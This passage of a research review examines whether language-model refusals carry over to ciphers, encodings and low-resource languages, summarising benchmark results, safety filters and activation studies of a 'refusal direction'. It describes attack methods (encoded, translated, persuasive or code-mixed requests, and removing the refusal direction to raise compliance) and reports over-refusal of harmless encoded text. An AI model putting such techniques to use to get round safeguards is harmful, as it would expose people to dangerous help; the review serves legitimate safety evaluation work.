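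### What happens when a model can read the encoding

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) raised the concern that safety training done mainly in natural language may not cover ciphers. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 440 unsafe requests and 20 rewritten versions of each, including four encodings. A small model trained on human labels judged whether each response gave substantial help.

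Seven of the eight models answered between 16% and 68% of the plain requests, but no more than 5% in any encoding. They mostly responded to the encoded requests with nonsense because they couldn't read them, and the benchmark counts nonsense as refusal. Mistral 7B, which answered 67% of the plain requests, therefore looks almost perfectly safe when the requests are encoded.

GPT-4o was the exception, answering 30% of the plain requests, 42% and 46% of those in two of the encodings, and 10% and 0% of those in the other two. Xie and colleagues suggest that the increases occur because GPT-4o is better at understanding complex instructions. This fits the prediction that models give more harmful answers once they can read a form that their safety training didn't cover.

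Reading ability doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's results, though. It answered only 10% of the requests in one encoding, but Maskey and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-4o could decode 86% of harmless texts exactly in that encoding. The benchmark can't show whether GPT-4o recognized the harm and refused, or struggled to decode a request and answer it at the same time.

A model's ability to read a cipher also depends on the prompt. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, GPT-4o decoded 66% of harmless texts in one cipher without worked examples and 90% with them. Testers should therefore use similar prompts to measure comprehension and refusal.

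GPT-4o had a bigger weakness than encodings in these tests. Adding a persuasive argument in ordinary English raised the share of requests it answered by 52 to 65 percentage points, depending on the type of argument. Rewriting the requests in technical terms raised the share by 8 to 19 points for all eight models. Neither change makes a request hard to read, so a large part of the problem is not due to unfamiliar formats.

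*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a more recent run of the benchmark. Qwen3.5-27B complied with 17.1% of the original requests and an average of 25.4% across 19 rewritten versions. This average is weak evidence about encodings because it also includes translations, persuasion and changes of style, and persuasion had the largest effect.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful with very low scores, since a model that resists rewritten versions of one set of requests can still miss harm in another. After further training on supportive, psychologically informed refusals, Qwen complied with almost none of the requests, original or rewritten. But it refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a different benchmark, down from 59% before the training.

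### Will models decode harmful text?

In a June 2025 study of encrypted text, Maskey and colleagues asked models to decode harmful text, without asking them to carry out any instructions in it. They distinguished two aspects of safety. *Instruction refusal* is whether a model declines when the encoded text is a harmful instruction. *Generation safety* is whether it avoids writing harmful text, even if nothing in the readable part of the prompt suggests harm.

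The researchers used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful answers. They encoded each one in nine ways, using ciphers that replace letters, ciphers that rearrange them, simple encodings and modern encryption. The five models made little progress on the harder methods, so the safety results cover the four easier ones. For each model, the measure of safety was:

drop in accuracy = decoding accuracy on harmless text − decoding accuracy on harmful text

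The table shows the share of texts that each model decoded exactly, averaged over the four easier methods.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that models able to decode text refuse too much, produce unsafe text, or both. Claude's decoding accuracy fell by 25 points on harmful instructions, which they count as over-refusal because decoding a harmful instruction reveals only the instruction. GPT-4o decoded harmful answers about as well as harmless texts, which they count as unsafe. Mistral Large and Gemini decoded too little to show either problem.

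These judgments, like the dispute over translation, depend on what a model should do with harmful text that a user supplies. The harmful answers in this test were also short openings with little usable content, so the fact that GPT-4o decoded them is weak evidence that it would decode a full set of dangerous instructions.

A drop in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because small decoding mistakes can cause one too. On the letter-substitution cipher where Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, a looser score that gives credit for partly correct text fell by the same amount, from 1.00 to 0.65, as it would if Claude had refused about a third of the instructions outright. On another cipher, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the looser score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, because Claude decoded most of the harmful text with small mistakes.

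Maskey and colleagues attribute this second pattern to safety training, which they think suppresses exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones. Ordinary decoding errors are a simpler explanation. The harmless texts ranged from Shakespeare to news headlines, so they may have been easier or harder to decode than the harmful ones for reasons unrelated to safety. In one cipher, GPT-4o was more accurate on harmful answers (95%) than on harmless texts (90%). Claude probably refused some of the harmful instructions, but fewer than the average drop of 25 points suggests.

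### Refusing anything that looks encoded

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize harm in encoded requests or refuse encoded text in general. The study gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, using an encoding that replaces individual characters. All four models could read the encoding, decoding 88% to 98% of the text samples. The table shows how often they refused and the resulting selectivity in percentage points.

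| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Selectivity, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded | Selectivity, encoded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama refused harmless prompts in this encoding just as often as harmful ones, so its refusals don't show that it took the content into account. Testing only harmful prompts would have missed this, because all four models look safe on them. Llama refused them 7 percentage points more often than in plain English, and Mistral 53 points more. Llama and Tülu started from the same pretrained model, so the difference between them must come from post-training.

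Llama still refused requests in encoded text, but it no longer distinguished those that deserved a refusal from those that didn't. This is the opposite of what simple mismatched generalization predicts.

The encoding was only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues had placed the encoded text in a template with instructions that described the encoding and told the model to work with it. When they put ordinary text in the same template, Llama refused 83% of the harmless prompts, and Tülu's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 16% to 46%. Both models were reacting largely to the template, perhaps because it resembles attacks that their developers trained them to refuse. The template barely affected Qwen, whose refusals of harmless prompts rose from 12% to 33% only when the text itself was encoded. Without this control, a tester would attribute the template's effect to the encoding.

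The results also changed with the encoding. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could read a second encoding perfectly, but Tülu refused only 44% of harmful prompts in it, compared with 95% in plain English. Poor comprehension can't explain this format gap of 51 points. Llama's refusals of harmful prompts fell to 59%, and it still refused 41% of harmless ones. Qwen did much better, refusing 86% of harmful prompts and 9% of harmless ones. Mistral couldn't read this encoding at all and refused every prompt in it.

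The gaps in Tülu and Llama are the clearest signs here that a model can read encoded text without reliably refusing harmful requests written in it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the unrefused prompts received harmful answers, because their automatic judge of attack success was unreliable. It marked 61% to 70% of the answers to plain, harmless prompts as successful attacks. Their refusal judge counted replies that only repeated the encoded text as refusals, which is largely why they discarded three other encodings.

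In these studies, a model that can't read an encoded prompt may produce nonsense, as most did in SORRY-Bench, or refuse it, as Mistral did here. A model that can read the prompt may answer too often, refuse everything, or distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same model can also respond differently to different encodings. Models therefore don't move steadily from nonsense to harmful answers and then to careful refusals as their reading ability improves.

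A model that refuses all encoded text is less useful to programmers, who work with encoded data in places like emails and log files, and to people who solve ciphers as puzzles. Refusing all of it might be reasonable if only attackers used encoded text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether models should do this.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked Tülu through its post-training, which used example answers, then preference comparisons, then reinforcement learning. Its selectivity rose from 55 to 80 points in plain English and from 20 to 46 in the first encoding. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Tülu's developers had included training data to reduce these refusals, and some of the benefit evidently carried over to encoded text. But the gap between plain and encoded text was about 35 points at both the beginning and the end. A benchmark with only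 harmful prompts would not have shown the improvement on encoded text, because Tülu's refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%.

Other evidence suggests that this carry-over has limits. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026) studied language games, which are playful alterations of language, and reports that safety training on one game failed to extend to even slight variations of it.

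### Filters that cannot decode

Maskey and colleagues also tested separate safety filters, placed before or after GPT-4o, on the same decoding tasks. The table shows the share of texts that GPT-4o still decoded exactly with each filter in place. An ideal filter would let harmless texts through and block harmful answers.

| Filter | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
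| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Unusual-text filter, before the model | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama Guard, before the model | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard, after the model | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o checking its own output | 48% | 6% | 2% |

Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, had almost no effect when it was given only the encoded input, because it couldn't decode the text. After GPT-4o had decoded the text into plain English, the same classifier blocked most of the harmful material and let harmless texts through.

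The unusual-text filter blocks text that GPT-2, a small early language model, rates as improbable. It blocked most text in one cipher, whether or not it was harmful, and had no apparent effect on another encoding.

Output filters worked because GPT-4o's output was readable. If a model replied in the encoding, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 Base64 tests, an output filter that couldn't decode the reply would have the same difficulty as an input filter. The output filters also stopped GPT-4o from decoding harmful instructions, which Maskey and colleagues count as over-refusal.

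They propose a small filter model that learns from the main model how to decode. When it detects a harmful request, it would warn the main model instead of blocking the request, so the main model could still decode a suspicious message but answer more cautiously. The version of Llama Guard in these tests was built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and a newer filter may already decode more. Zhang and colleagues add that developers need to measure false alarms on harmless encoded text, because a filter's results on plain prompts don't show how it will handle encoded ones.

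Filters also make commercial models harder to study. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an apparent refusal can come from an input classifier, the model or an output filter. When harmless prompts that sound harmful were sent to Claude Opus 5, a classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the apparent refusals. These prompts were not encoded, but when a commercial system refuses an encoded request, it may similarly be because a filter intervened or because refusal training carried over.

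### Do the gaps remain in newer models?

Some open models from 2025 show small gaps between plain text and Base64. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared that model with three others on safety tests in both formats, and concluded that encoding had minimal effect. Most of their results support this, but on prompts about crime, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate fell from 99.6% in plain text to 89.4% in Base64, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 95.5% to 84.8%. Kimi K2's fell from 100% to 97%.

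The crime category had only about 66 Base64 prompts, so these differences are imprecise. The pass rates also don't separate refusals from failures to decode. *Kimi K2* warns that prompts can lose their intended meaning after several rounds of transformation, which makes the outputs less meaningful.

Broader attack tests give some indirect evidence about the leading models of 2026. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker must spend to find a method that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

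Results like these make it less likely that the best-defended models still answer a third of harmful requests in a well-known encoding, as GPT-4 did in 2023. But the results combine many kinds of attack, so the success rate for encoded requests could be much higher than an overall rate of 2%. They also don't show whether these models still help with harmless encoded text.

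## Do refusals carry over to low-resource languages?

Small open models refuse harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages than in English, although in many of the cases where they fail to refuse, they produce nonsense rather than harmful answers. In some leading models, the gap has almost disappeared for widely spoken languages such as Hindi and Arabic. Few tests of those models cover low-resource languages, so it is harder to say whether the same is true there.

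### Early results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of safety across languages. In one of the earliest, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4. They reported that this got answers to 79% of the requests with low-resource languages and under 15% with high-resource ones. The 79% counts a request as answered if it worked in any of several languages, and it includes the kind of Scots Gaelic answers that Souly and colleagues found mostly useless. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

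Some models from this period also did badly in languages with many speakers, and average scores could hide this. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reanalysed one test covering ten languages. The open model Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness, but scored 94 in English and 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT averaged higher than Google's PaLM 2 (86 against 82) but scored lower in its weakest language (63 against 70). The researchers recommend reporting the score for the worst language as well as the average.

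### The gap between English and Somali

Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, checked the translations behind the comparison of four small open models in English and Somali. Because every output was refused, answered or unclear, the format gap splits exactly into two parts:

format gap = increase in unclear outputs + increase in harmful answers

The table gives the gap and its parts in percentage points.

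| Model | Refused in English | Format gap (95% interval) | From unclear outputs | From harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 93 (88 to 98) | 81 | 12 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 78 (68 to 87) | 91 | −13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 71 (61 to 80) | 71 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 40 (31 to 50) | 30 | 10 |

Qwen had a 71-point gap but no increase in harmful answers, and Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English. Dahir reread the 30 Somali outputs labelled as harmful answers and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali. The rest were mostly short assertions, technical text in a mixture of languages, or broken and repetitive Somali.

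All nine coherent answers came from Gemma, which had answered none of the harmful prompts in English. Ranking the four models by refusals would make Gemma look the safest in Somali because it has the smallest gap, even though it was the only one that gave fluent harmful help in that language.

Dahir compared the judge's labels with a native speaker's on 74 outputs, and the labels matched every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Dahir was also the translator and could see the judge's label and reasoning while checking, and because most of the outputs were easy to classify.

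Dahir's results may overstate the gap between English and Somali. Dahir took the English prompts from two well-known benchmarks, so developers may have trained their models on them, but the Somali versions were almost certainly new to the models. Three of the four models also ran in a compressed form, which may harm their Somali more than their English. Even so, these problems are unlikely to account for gaps of 40 to 93 points.

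Somali is not among the 23 languages Aya was built for. Aya's result therefore doesn't show how training on Somali would affect refusals, though it suggests that training on many other languages isn't enough to make refusals carry over to Somali.

### Which languages researchers study

Most safety research covers only English. Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 by a major group of language-technology conferences and workshops, and removed 28% as unrelated. Of the remaining papers from 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 (23%) covered at least one other language. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

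The survey included only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it missed some relevant work. But its figures for developers show a similar imbalance. Of the 24 top-ranked models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming.

A review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages from other regions. The few that exist include *TukaBench* and one covering Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The review concludes that safety weakens in underrepresented languages, but some of its most striking figures come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many of the benchmarks are translated from English. It is therefore better evidence that the problem has been widespread than of how large it is in today's leading models.

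### Leading models in widely spoken languages

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives results by language for three models. The tests covered English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi. For three of these languages, the table shows how often the models responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones.

| Model | Harmless responses: English | Arabic | Hindi | Over-refusal: English | Arabic | Hindi |
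|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.25% | 0.49% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.39% | 1.09% | 1.11% |

None of the models was noticeably less safe outside English. Sonnet and Opus had their lowest rates of harmless responses in English, and no model's rate varied by more than 1.4 points across the seven languages. Sonnet and Opus also refused harmless requests more often in Arabic and Hindi than in English, so part of their apparent advantage in those languages may be general caution. Over-refusal was rare in all three models.

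These figures are not quite refusal rates, because safe or off-topic answers can also count as harmless responses. None of the seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same languages but gives only a combined figure, 94.7% without a system prompt. That figure could hide a weaker language, since rates of 96% in six languages and 87% in the seventh would give the same average.

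Models can also over-refuse outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. One model refused unsafe prompts at a similar rate in every language, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. The other model refused too little outside English, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

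Some newer models almost never refuse medical questions in African languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Because the questions were harmless, the results don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests in Swahili or Zulu.

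Among open models, the gap varies widely. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates, averaged over a group of low-resource languages, from 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 37.2% for the most vulnerable model. A low-resource language therefore does not necessarily lead to harmful answers.

### Joint tests by government institutes

An international network of AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and native speakers checked the results.

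On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which score belongs to which model. Results in other languages were within about 10% to 15% of those in English, a much smaller difference than Dahir found in Somali. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the institutes counted any safe, relevant answer as acceptable and included some harmless prompts.

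Chinese and Japanese, both high-resource languages, also lagged behind English, so the differences didn't simply follow the divide between high- and low-resource languages. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm, so for some uses the choice of model may matter more than the choice of language.

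The network's next test, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), ran two models as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The models passed an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks. The overall pass rate was highest in English, but only because of the stronger model's results, and no language was consistently safer or less safe across the kinds of task.

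This is weak evidence about refusals. Some tasks were harmless requests that the agent had to complete safely, and it could fail them by refusing or by using a tool incorrectly. Even in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. The test also ran only once per language and model, and a two-point difference is about three tasks.

### What translation can hide

A poor translation can make a model look safer, because a model rarely gives useful help with a request it can't understand. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simple translation no longer defeated the safeguards of the models it tested, but that poor machine translation had been hiding their weaknesses in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Translation errors can also affect widely spoken languages. The institutes' machine translations into Cantonese, which has more than 85 million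 native speakers, often slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy editing.

Agents are also harder to test in other languages because their tools need translating too. Seah and colleagues describe cases where a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool, which sometimes made the tool fail. A tester could mistake the agent's resulting inaction for safe behaviour.

Even an accurate translation keeps the subject matter of the original test. Some prompts in the institutes' Telugu set asked about people with Japanese names and addresses, because one of the source datasets was Japanese. A translated test may also miss local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B described toxic local products as safe for people when it answered in Hausa. The same model had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison of open models, so a model can reliably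 refuse translated requests and still give dangerous advice in answer to an innocent question.

A word's meaning can also differ between cultures. Yong and colleagues explain that in South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult aimed at people of Asian descent whom the speaker considers too Western. A literal translation would probably lose the insult, and the model could then answer harmlessly without having received the harmful request.

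The way models refuse also differs between languages. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which can seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes steered the user towards a legal alternative without saying no. Searching for translations of "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals and exaggerate the gap in refusal rates.

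#### Mixed and romanised text

Lemofouet and colleagues point out that mixing languages in one message is normal in many African communities. They cite Song and colleagues (2025), who used such mixing to get past GPT-3.5's safeguards up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%. Newer models may resist this better. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful prompts in nine arrangements of English with Spanish or Chinese. But Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages, so the same model could do worse with a mixture of English and Hausa.

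People also write languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, especially when typing on a phone. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page recommends using a language's native script for the best results, which implies that its models may handle romanised text less well. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested the safety of ten models with 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, all in native scripts, so its results may not apply to the same requests in Latin letters.

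#### Judges that misread answers

The institutes also compared an automatic judge with human annotators. In the test of ordinary conversations, the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Chinese. These error rates are as large as many of the differences between languages a tester might want to measure. Vij and colleagues therefore used the human labels for their main results.

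The judge most often erred by accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. Models gave such answers in several languages, including Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and Swahili. In Cantonese, the judge also accepted answers that encouraged a harmful idea without giving detailed steps.

Judges did worse when assessing agents. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were generally more lenient than people, but in Chinese they were stricter.

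### How a language differs from a data format

When an English request is put into JSON, the model still reads English words and can usually reply in English. But a request in Somali requires it to understand Somali and, in most cases, to write it. A model might therefore misunderstand the request, understand it and answer anyway, or be unable to express a refusal clearly. In a study of 23 languages, Aziz and colleagues try to distinguish some of these failures by examining the models' internal activations.

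Weak comprehension of low-resource languages is a serious problem in smaller models. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also scored the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.5 in English and an average of 2.7 in low-resource languages, while the 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 4.8 to 4.0. A refusal gap in the smaller model is therefore more likely to be partly due to poor comprehension.

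The way models divide text into tokens may contribute. The four models in Dahir's study used about 1.1 tokens per English word but 2.2 to 2.5 per Somali word, so they split Somali words into fragments more often. The number of tokens per word doesn't predict refusals by itself, though. Gemma used the fewest per Somali word and refused most often, but Aya used the second-fewest and refused least often.

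Better comprehension won't necessarily close the gap, since a model that used to give unclear outputs can start giving harmful answers, as GPT-4's Base64 results suggested. Training a model further in a new language can also weaken its existing safeguards, even if all the training data is harmless, according to work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues. A developer who adapts an open model to Somali should therefore test its refusals again in both Somali and English.

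The two causes are easier to separate in the strongest models. On a translated exam, Claude Fable 5.2's Swahili score was 99.2% of its English score, and its Yoruba score was 98.5%. If it refused far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba than in English, poor reading would be an unlikely explanation, although a multiple-choice exam doesn't test how well it writes. The refusal tests in the Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1 cards include neither language. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored only 87% as high in Yoruba as in English, so testers would need harmless Yoruba requests as a control before attributing a gap to refusal training.

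## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and answer anyway?

Small open models do both, and which is more common depends on the model and the language. When a harmful request is in a low-resource language, the model often registers the harm internally, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. This fits mismatched generalization, because the model detects the harm but its refusal training has not carried over to that language. In the languages with the least training data, some models can hardly distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording. This fits weak comprehension, and making the model quicker to refuse would not fix it.

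The answers alone can't show which failure occurred, since the model doesn't refuse in either case. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, which outsiders can do only with open models. Most of the models in these studies have 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### How a refusal direction works

A model produces an activation for every token at each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation at the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

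They record these activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

*d* = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

Dividing *d* by its length gives the refusal direction *v*, which has a length of 1. The harmfulness score of any prompt *x* is the projection of its activation *h*(*x*) onto that direction:

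*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 4) and harmless ones (2, 0). Then *d* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Harmful prompts score 6.2 on average and harmless ones 1.2. A new prompt with the activation (4, 3) scores 4.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

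Researchers can also change the score while the model runs. Adding λ*v* to the activation raises the score by λ, and subtracting *s*(*x*)*v* sets it to zero. If the model then refuses more or less often, the direction affects refusals.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call *v* a refusal direction in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Aziz and colleagues calculate it in much the same way but call it a harmfulness direction. In English, models refuse nearly all harmful prompts and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could come from the harm in the request, from the model's preparation to refuse, or from both. The method finds a direction for any two groups of prompts, as it did for configuration files and prose.

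### A direction that many languages share

Wang and colleagues tested whether a direction from one language controls refusals in others. They translated English prompts into 13 languages and used a classifier to label each answer as refusal or compliance. Removing the English direction made the models comply with far more of the harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, typically raising compliance to around 90% or higher. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, and Gemma-2-9B then complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages.

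"Universal across safety-aligned languages" means that a direction from any language in which a model reliably refuses will also control its refusals in the others. Each model therefore seems to use one refusal mechanism across these languages. "Reliably" is a loose standard here, since Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of the harmful requests in Thai, one of the source languages.

Yoruba was the clear exception. The three main models complied with 57% to 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction to Gemma only reduced its compliance from 58% to 28%.

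If the mechanism is shared across languages, something must keep it from working in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

However, the silhouette score doesn't track refusals. Llama's score in Yoruba was 0.32, higher than in German, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The score depends on distances across the thousands of numbers in an activation, most of which probably have little to do with harm, so two groups can score as overlapping and still separate well along a single direction.

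#### Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with three more languages on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after each change.

| Language | Unchanged | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
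|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | not reported | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.07 |

Results in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, were much like those in English. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction cut compliance by about half, so the mechanism for refusing works there to some extent, but the model still failed to refuse many requests. These figures count every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, including nonsense.

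Removing a direction can't raise compliance much when it already stands at 88% or 92%. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of the remaining refusals that disappear:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction in Bashkir, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.81, so the direction accounts for most of the few refusals in Bashkir.

In the reverse test, removing the direction calculated from Bashkir prompts had almost no effect in English, and compliance in Bashkir fell to 72% instead of rising. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusals in any language. This conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because by the same formula, removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English.

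One would expect weak results from such languages. If a model almost never refuses in Bashkir, the difference between how it processes harmful and harmless prompts can't contain much that leads to refusal.

A study that reads only one layer may also miss a signal that is present at others. Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, but the Bashkir signal resembled the English one most at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that the order and position of safety signals differ between models. Ivanova's results also come from one model and from machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

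### Harm that the model detects but does not act on

Aziz and colleagues disputed the idea that models fail in low-resource languages because they don't represent harm in those languages. They extended the same set of prompts to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. The low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. The table shows refusal rates.

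| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low but were higher than the roughly 1% in high-resource languages, so selectivity fell more than the harmful column shows. The extreme case is Yoruba, where Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 3.7 points.

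The researchers calculated one direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it at the most sensitive layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages.

The AUC measures how well the scores separated the two kinds of prompt. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so a useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the models refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. A complete lack of information about harm therefore can't explain many of the failures.

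The scores were lower, though. Suppose harmful prompts average 8 in English and harmless ones 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the averages in Amharic are 4 and 1, the two groups may still be easy to tell apart, but most harmful prompts score too low to trigger a refusal. Prompts in low-resource languages also needed a larger addition of the direction before refusals peaked, which supports this explanation.

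Aziz and colleagues call these "action failures", but their refusal figures don't show that the models acted on the requests, because their judge counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals. In Dahir's Somali tests, three of four small models mostly gave unclear output, so some of the non-refusals here may also be nonsense. The AUC results don't depend on the judge.

### Repairing refusals with a calibrated classifier

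If the signal is present but too low, a developer could adjust the threshold for refusal. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier to do this. It combines the directions from the high-resource languages into ten axes, which capture more than a single average direction. A logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, then uses each prompt's position on those axes to predict whether it is harmful. They trained it on prompts in the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The target-language prompts help set the threshold.

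When a new prompt scores above the threshold, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations; otherwise, it removes that direction. The model's weights do not change.

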